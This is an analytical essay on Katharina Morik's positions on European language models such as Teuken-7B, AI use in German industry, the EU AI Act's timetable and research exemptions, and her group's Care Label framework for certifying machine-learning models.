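Morik's example of a European language model is Teuken-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It came out of OpenGPT-X, a project funded by the economics ministry. In her essay, she wrote that developers had trained it for all European languages. At the hearing, she put the number at 24, the number of official EU languages.

At the hearing, she reported a success from the previous week, almost certainly the Teuken model, though she did not name it. She said it protected privacy, respected copyright, saved 36 percent of the energy, matched Mistral AI and outperformed Llama 2. She did not specify which of the French company's several models she meant, or what the energy saving was measured against. Outperforming Llama 2 was also less impressive by then, because Meta had released its successor the month before. Her figures show that the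 project had produced a respectable small model, but not that it had caught up with the leading models.

Germany's public computing capacity was barely enough even for a model of this size. Bienert told the committee that development had been badly delayed because the Jülich machine was not available, and that there would be further delays with larger models.

Morik proposed that the Lamarr Institute publish an open-source process chain, the whole series of steps for building a language model, along with the finished model. Researchers across Europe could then work on responsible models of their own. A German company that only downloads a foreign open model can run it on its own computers and keep its data there, but it usually cannot find out exactly what the model learned from or build the next version itself.

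### Language models as an interface

Morik wrote in her essay that large language models "are not everything". She sees them as an interface to many other services. She argued that the internet made its breakthrough only with the World Wide Web, and the smartphone only with the uniform design of apps. Similarly, a language model could take a request in ordinary words, pass it to a specialised program and return the result. She found it particularly exciting that language models could trigger actions, such as controlling robots or running automated experiments in medicine and chemistry.

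This limited claim does not amount to calling language models hype. Morik did not use the word at the hearing, where she presented the new German model as good news, and searches found no other statement by her on AI hype. Some of her colleagues have been more critical in essays that appear alongside hers, though their opinions are not evidence of her own. Wahlster wrote that generative AI had set off the current hype because its "wow effect" quickly impresses novices, and Kersting criticised the "gigantomania" of ever larger models.

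By late 2026 much of what she described has happened. Language models operate other software and often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. But her comparison with the web and apps understates what the models do themselves, because they can now write programs, whereas a web browser gives access to a service that somebody else has programmed.

The smartphone comparison also gives Europe reason to worry. Apple and Google control the main app stores and set the terms on which European companies offer their apps there. If language models become the usual way to reach other services, their owners could gain similar power. This risk makes owning a capable model more important than Morik's remark suggests.

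Few of those owners are European. The strongest models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best models that anyone can download are Chinese. Europe's data have therefore not yet given it a lead. Morik's claim may still be right, because she predicted better models for applications rather than the best general model. To test it, researchers would have to compare a model trained on industrial data with a leading general model on the same factory task.

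Smaller models could improve Europe's chances. Wahlster wrote that they need far less energy than large ones, often perform just as well in a specific application, and produce fewer made-up answers because they cover a narrower field. If so, good industrial data would matter more, and the shortage of computers would matter less. Wahlster still considered large models the best choice for answering questions on any subject. Small models also have to compete with general models that keep getting better at specialised work.

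### The use of AI in German industry

In her essay, Morik wrote that German companies were still hesitant to use AI commercially, although they could benefit enormously. She discussed what holds them back in an interview with *PlusMinus*. According to the Lamarr Institute, she said that scientific expertise and technical knowledge are generally available, and that what matters now is how consistently companies integrate AI into their processes. The institute adds that AI usually pays off when a company links several steps, for example by evaluating data from production, logistics and quality control together. It is unclear whether this explanation also comes from Morik.

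Her point about expertise seems to conflict with her 2022 complaint that the centres could not train enough skilled people. Research institutes may have the knowledge while companies lack employees who can apply it, but the institute's summary does not include that distinction.

The available figures show that many companies have started:

- Early in 2025, 42 percent of German industrial companies were using AI in production, according to Bitkom's *Industrial AI Zukunft der Industrie* (2025). It also found that 82 percent expected AI to be decisive for their industry's competitiveness.
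- Across the whole economy, about 40 percent of companies use AI in their business processes. This figure comes from the business association Wirtschaftsrat's *Einsatzpotenziale von Künstlicher Intelligenz in Industrie und Energiewirtschaft* (2025), which describes it as a clear increase on previous years.

The numbers are probably higher by now, but they do not measure what Morik was talking about. A factory that tests AI on one machine counts as a user just like one that has connected its entire production. Bienert told the committee that some large corporations had AI teams of 100 to 200 people, while small and medium-sized firms lagged behind, partly for lack of resources.

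He also linked sovereignty to adoption. He said many companies hesitate to use large AI models because they would have to put their data into the cloud, and he expected open European models to change that. *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to the CDU, takes a similar view. It interprets the patchy use of ChatGPT in German business as a sign that an American model fits poorly with local laws, routines and business models, and sees an opening for European developers. But the foundation also found that the users tend to be larger, highly digitised firms in knowledge-intensive industries. This suggests that many of the other firms are short of digital systems and usable data, a problem that a European model would not solve.

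## The AI Act, certification and research

Some German companies also hold back from AI because they are unsure what the law will require of them. But in her essay for Plattform Lernende Systeme, Morik wrote that the AI Act could be a "unique selling point" for European products. She added that it is now important to introduce certification quickly and in a practical way.

The AI Act classifies AI systems by how risky their use is. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring, education, credit scoring, border control and critical infrastructure. Separate rules apply to general-purpose models such as large language models.

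### From a "third path" to a selling point

Morik spoke of a European approach to AI before the Act existed. In 2020 she told Humboldt Kosmos that she wanted more exchange with Australia because "there they prefer our third path for dealing with artificial intelligence". The magazine does not explain "third path", which in European debates usually means a course between American corporate freedom and Chinese state control.

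The article does not mention human-centred AI either, but Morik's other work at the time went in that direction. She told the Bundestag committee that she had helped prepare a 2019 meeting in Paris called AI for Humanity, which led to a book. Her group cites a chapter of that book, on trustworthy AI, as one origin of its certification method. She also told the committee that the Lamarr Institute employs no clickworkers, people who label data for low pay, because it does not consider the practice humane. It is therefore plausible to connect the "third path" to the AI Act, but Morik did not do so herself.

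Morik wanted to make regulation work in practice, and her answers about it at the hearing were mostly about tools. Holger Mann of the SPD asked how business and research could help protect people from the risks of AI. According to the Bundestag transcript, Morik named the Bonn test catalogue, a guide that she and her colleagues had written with companies to cover every step of a project. She also mentioned privacy-protecting techniques whose use an examiner can certify.

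Maximilian Funke-Kaiser of the FDP then asked how to get more German companies to take part in international standardisation. Morik first replied that German research was very well placed, and he had to repeat that he meant standards. She then named the test catalogue and her own care labels, and said Germany was at least among the leaders in trustworthy AI. She did not explain how to bring companies onto the standards committees, which is a gap in her case because the Act will give legal weight to the committees' standards but not to a research group's catalogue.

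The Act can help European sellers only if buyers value trustworthiness, Europe is good at testing and explaining models, and certificates are cheap enough. Corina Apachiţe of the car supplier AUMOVIO supports the claim about buyers, writing in the same collection as Morik that companies which comply early send a strong signal to customers and investors. Neither she nor Morik gave sales figures. The claim about buyers is more convincing for a braking system than for a program that writes advertisements.

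The legal scholar Ruth Janal pointed out there that the Act applies to any AI intended for the European market, wherever its developer is based. This weakens Morik's argument. If American and Chinese companies must meet the same requirements, compliance alone cannot set a European product apart within the EU. European companies gain only if they comply more cheaply or more convincingly, or if customers elsewhere care about European rules. Janal also warned that international technology companies have often ignored EU requirements. Without enforcement, the companies that obey the Act would bear its costs and gain little.

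According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, the European Commission estimates extra costs of 23,850 to 40,400 euros per system for certain high-risk systems. A manufacturer can spread this cost over thousands of identical machines, but a start-up with a single customised product cannot.

### How the Care Label framework works

Morik's essay recommends her group's Care Label framework as one way to make testing practical. Morik, Kotthaus and colleagues described the framework in two 2021 papers, *The Care Label Concept* and *Yes we care!*, the second of which appeared in a journal in 2022. They wrote for people who want to use a learned model like a washing machine, without studying how it works. They also hoped the labels would make specific regulation possible, for example of energy consumption.

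The process starts with what researchers already know about a method, regardless of the computer it runs on. Experts record in a database which yes-or-no criteria the method meets, such as whether it gives exact results or reports how uncertain it is. They group the criteria into categories and grade each category from A to D. Many methods consist of interchangeable parts, so each part gets its own grades, and the worst grade normally counts for the whole method.

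Software then tests a particular implementation on a particular computer. It feeds the program artificial data with known answers and compares the results. It also runs the program on larger and larger inputs to check whether time and memory use grow as the theory predicts. This step matters because a programmer can implement a fast method badly. The software also measures energy use.

The results appear on a label with two segments. The first has coloured grades for the method, from green to red as on the EU's energy labels, and badges for special properties such as a built-in measure of uncertainty. The second has check marks for the tests the program passed, along with its time, memory and energy use. If the same method runs on a different computer, only the second segment changes.

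In *Yes we care!*, the group applied the framework to Markov random fields, the type of probabilistic model that Piatkowski had adapted to very simple processors. Probabilities in such a model can be calculated exactly or approximately. On a test problem with 196 variables, the exact algorithm took 9.86 seconds and used 417 watt-seconds of energy, while the approximate one took 0.6 milliseconds and used 0.02 watt-seconds. The exact algorithm received an A for reliability and a D for runtime, and the approximate one received a D for reliability and a B for runtime. From these grades, a user who knows nothing about either algorithm can see the trade-off between reliability and speed.

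### A label for image recognition

Neural networks, on which most current AI is based, are harder to label. The known mathematical guarantees do not distinguish one type of network from another, so Morik and colleagues graded individual trained models by comparing them with each other. They tested four models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Two of them, ResNet-18 and MobileNetV3-Large, produced these results on an ordinary processor:

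| Measurement | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV3-Large |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified correctly at the first attempt | 69.76% | 74.04% |
| Size (million parameters) | 11.69 | 5.48 |
| Energy for training (kilowatt-hours) | 6.55 | 35.13 |
| Time per image (milliseconds) | 31.41 | 28.01 |
| Energy per image (watt-seconds) | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| Loss of accuracy on corrupted images (older model AlexNet = 1) | 1.02 | 0.94 |
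| Answers that change from one video frame to the next | 8% | 7% |

MobileNet received an A for accuracy, size and computing steps, but a D for training energy, because its developers trained it for 600 rounds instead of 90. On these figures, its lower consumption per image would make up for the extra training energy only after about 340 million images. The label provides the numbers for this calculation, but users have to do it themselves. The paper itself seems to contain an error on this point, since it states that MobileNet uses more energy in operation than ResNet, while its own measurements show less.

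The grades for robustness are a more serious problem. MobileNet received As and Bs, which mean only that it did well compared with the other three models. The paper concludes from the same tests that neural networks are highly vulnerable and that nobody should use them in safety-critical areas. A buyer who sees an A could easily think the model is robust enough for such areas. To be useful for regulation, the label would need fixed thresholds for each use, such as a maximum error rate for a medical device.

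### What a label could do under the Act

The two papers do not match the label to the AI Act, which was still a proposal in 2021. Their content nevertheless allows a rough comparison with the main duties for high-risk systems:

| Duty | What a care label could contribute |
|---|---|
| Risk management throughout the system's life (Article 9) | Little, because it tests a program and not the harm it could do in use |
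| Data governance (Article 10) | Almost nothing, because it does not examine where training data came from or whether they are biased |
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Test results, hardware and resource use |
| Automatic logging (Article 12) | Nothing |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Nothing, apart from a badge for models that report their uncertainty |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Measurements of accuracy and robustness, but not backup plans or protection against most attacks |

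The label would therefore cover a minority of the duties, including some of the most technical ones. Morik names it in her essay alongside the process models of Fraunhofer IAIS, her group's partner institute near Bonn, which guide a company through a whole project. She does not present the label as a complete solution. For most high-risk uses, the Act lets providers assess their own systems, so an outside certificate would often be voluntary.

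She wrote that the framework now needs "further scaling" and many examples of good practice. In *Yes we care!*, Morik and colleagues admitted that people have to assemble the database and write the checks by hand, and called the automatic generation of tests from published research a very long-term goal. AI that writes software has probably brought this goal closer since 2022, but experts would still have to agree on the criteria. The published examples cover only probabilistic models and image classifiers, not the large language models that many companies now want to use.

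### Objections from business

Jörg Bienert of the KI Bundesverband told the committee that the laborious negotiations over the Act had held back innovation while they lasted. He said many companies had postponed decisions about AI because they did not know what the Act would require. He gave no figures, and he had earlier named other reasons for their caution, including the need to put data into the cloud.

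Bienert welcomed the Act's focus on risk and expected 80 to 90 percent of business applications to fall outside the high-risk group. But he complained that every company still has to take stock of its AI and set up procedures to confirm that its applications are not high-risk. He also thought that other laws already covered most high-risk uses, so the effort was out of proportion to the benefit. Nicole Büttner-Thiel of the start-up association feared that three authorities might examine the same data set under different laws, and she did not want five of a start-up's first ten employees to work in compliance.

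Part of this criticism supports Morik. If companies hesitate because the rules are vague, quick and practical certification would help them. Bienert himself said they were waiting for standards. But certification would not resolve his objection that the duties are unnecessary. His claim that the Act contains almost nothing to promote innovation goes too far, since the Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out systems under supervision. Büttner-Thiel considered these a particular opportunity.

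Apachiţe's warning is more credible because she also sees advantages in the Act. She wrote in September 2025 that its documentation duties add to existing ones and could make products more expensive. Fitting AI into the car industry's traditional processes could also slow innovation so much that a product is out of date when production begins. Cars' long development cycles would cause part of that delay even without the Act. She expects the industry's long experience with safety standards to make compliance easier. A small software company without that experience would find it harder to turn the Act into a selling point.

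### The timetable in late 2026

The EU has since given companies more time. The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, in June 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports the new dates:

- Transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.
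- The rules for high-risk systems in eight listed areas, including employment and education, will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned.
- Other high-risk rules, for AI in products such as machinery and medical devices, will follow in August 2028.

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the expected date for the Act to take full effect. ALFIE, a European research project, reports in its article *EU AI Act implementation* that the amendments also simplify some duties for smaller organisations and extend the restrictions on harmful uses such as intimate deepfakes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only given itself more time.

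Harmonised standards are meant to turn the Act's general duties into technical requirements. A company that follows them is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. The European standards bodies had not completed them when the Commission proposed the delay in late 2025, and the full set may not be ready by December 2027. Germany missed the August 2025 deadline for naming its supervisory authorities. A draft law from September 2025 gave the central role to the Federal Network Agency, which would bring Germany closer to the single, lean authority that Bienert wanted. The law's status in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

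The delay supports Morik's selling point because a certificate can distinguish a European product from competitors that do not have to comply until the end of 2027. But it also gives companies less reason to pay for a certificate, especially while the standards could still change.

### Research exemptions

The AI Act has two main exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It mainly protects companies working on future products, and it does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

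Wernick and Meding (2025), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, argue that the Act reaches more academic work than researchers assume. They point out that the research exemption in Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. Under the Act, a developer can place a system on the market without charging for it. Uploading a system to a public platform such as GitHub or Hugging Face, which the major machine learning conferences encourage, might therefore count as placing it on the market. The separate exemption for open-source software does not cover high-risk systems.

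Suppose a university group studies discrimination by building a program that ranks job applicants. If the group uses it only for its own research, the research exemption in Article 2(6) applies. If the group puts a working demonstration online with its paper, it might become the provider of a high-risk system, with the same duties as a company. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach 15 million euros. Boris Hollas raised a similar worry at the hearing, saying that a system his university had developed to recognise and greet museum visitors would probably count as high-risk.

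The Act defines making a system available on the market as supplying it in the course of a "commercial activity", and a free upload by a university does not look commercial. Wernick and Meding argue that the term must be read broadly because the Act also protects fundamental rights and covers public authorities, which could otherwise escape it by calling their work non-commercial. This argument is not conclusive, since a court could hold an authority responsible for a system it uses on citizens and still treat a research upload differently. There is no case law yet, and Wernick and Meding consider research organisations an unlikely target for enforcement.

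More convincingly, they argue that uncertainty can do harm even without fines, because university lawyers may advise against publishing code or models simply to be safe. As a precaution, the authors suggest publishing only a model's weights (its learned numerical settings) instead of a complete system, or stating clearly that it is intended for research. They want the EU to revise the Act or issue a binding interpretation. The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal recognised a need for guidance on both exemptions, mainly because of medical research.

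The question affects the open-source language models and open services that Morik wants the competence centres to provide. A published language model could count as a general-purpose model, and an open licence would remove only some of the duties that follow. A service that outsiders can use would be harder to defend as pure research than a set of model weights.

Morik did not discuss the research exemptions at the hearing, in her essay on Europe, in the two Care Label papers or in any of her other known interviews. She came closest when she asked that scientists be able to run experiments on large online platforms. That would give researchers new rights towards companies, but the request does not show whether she thinks the Act should apply to researchers' own work.
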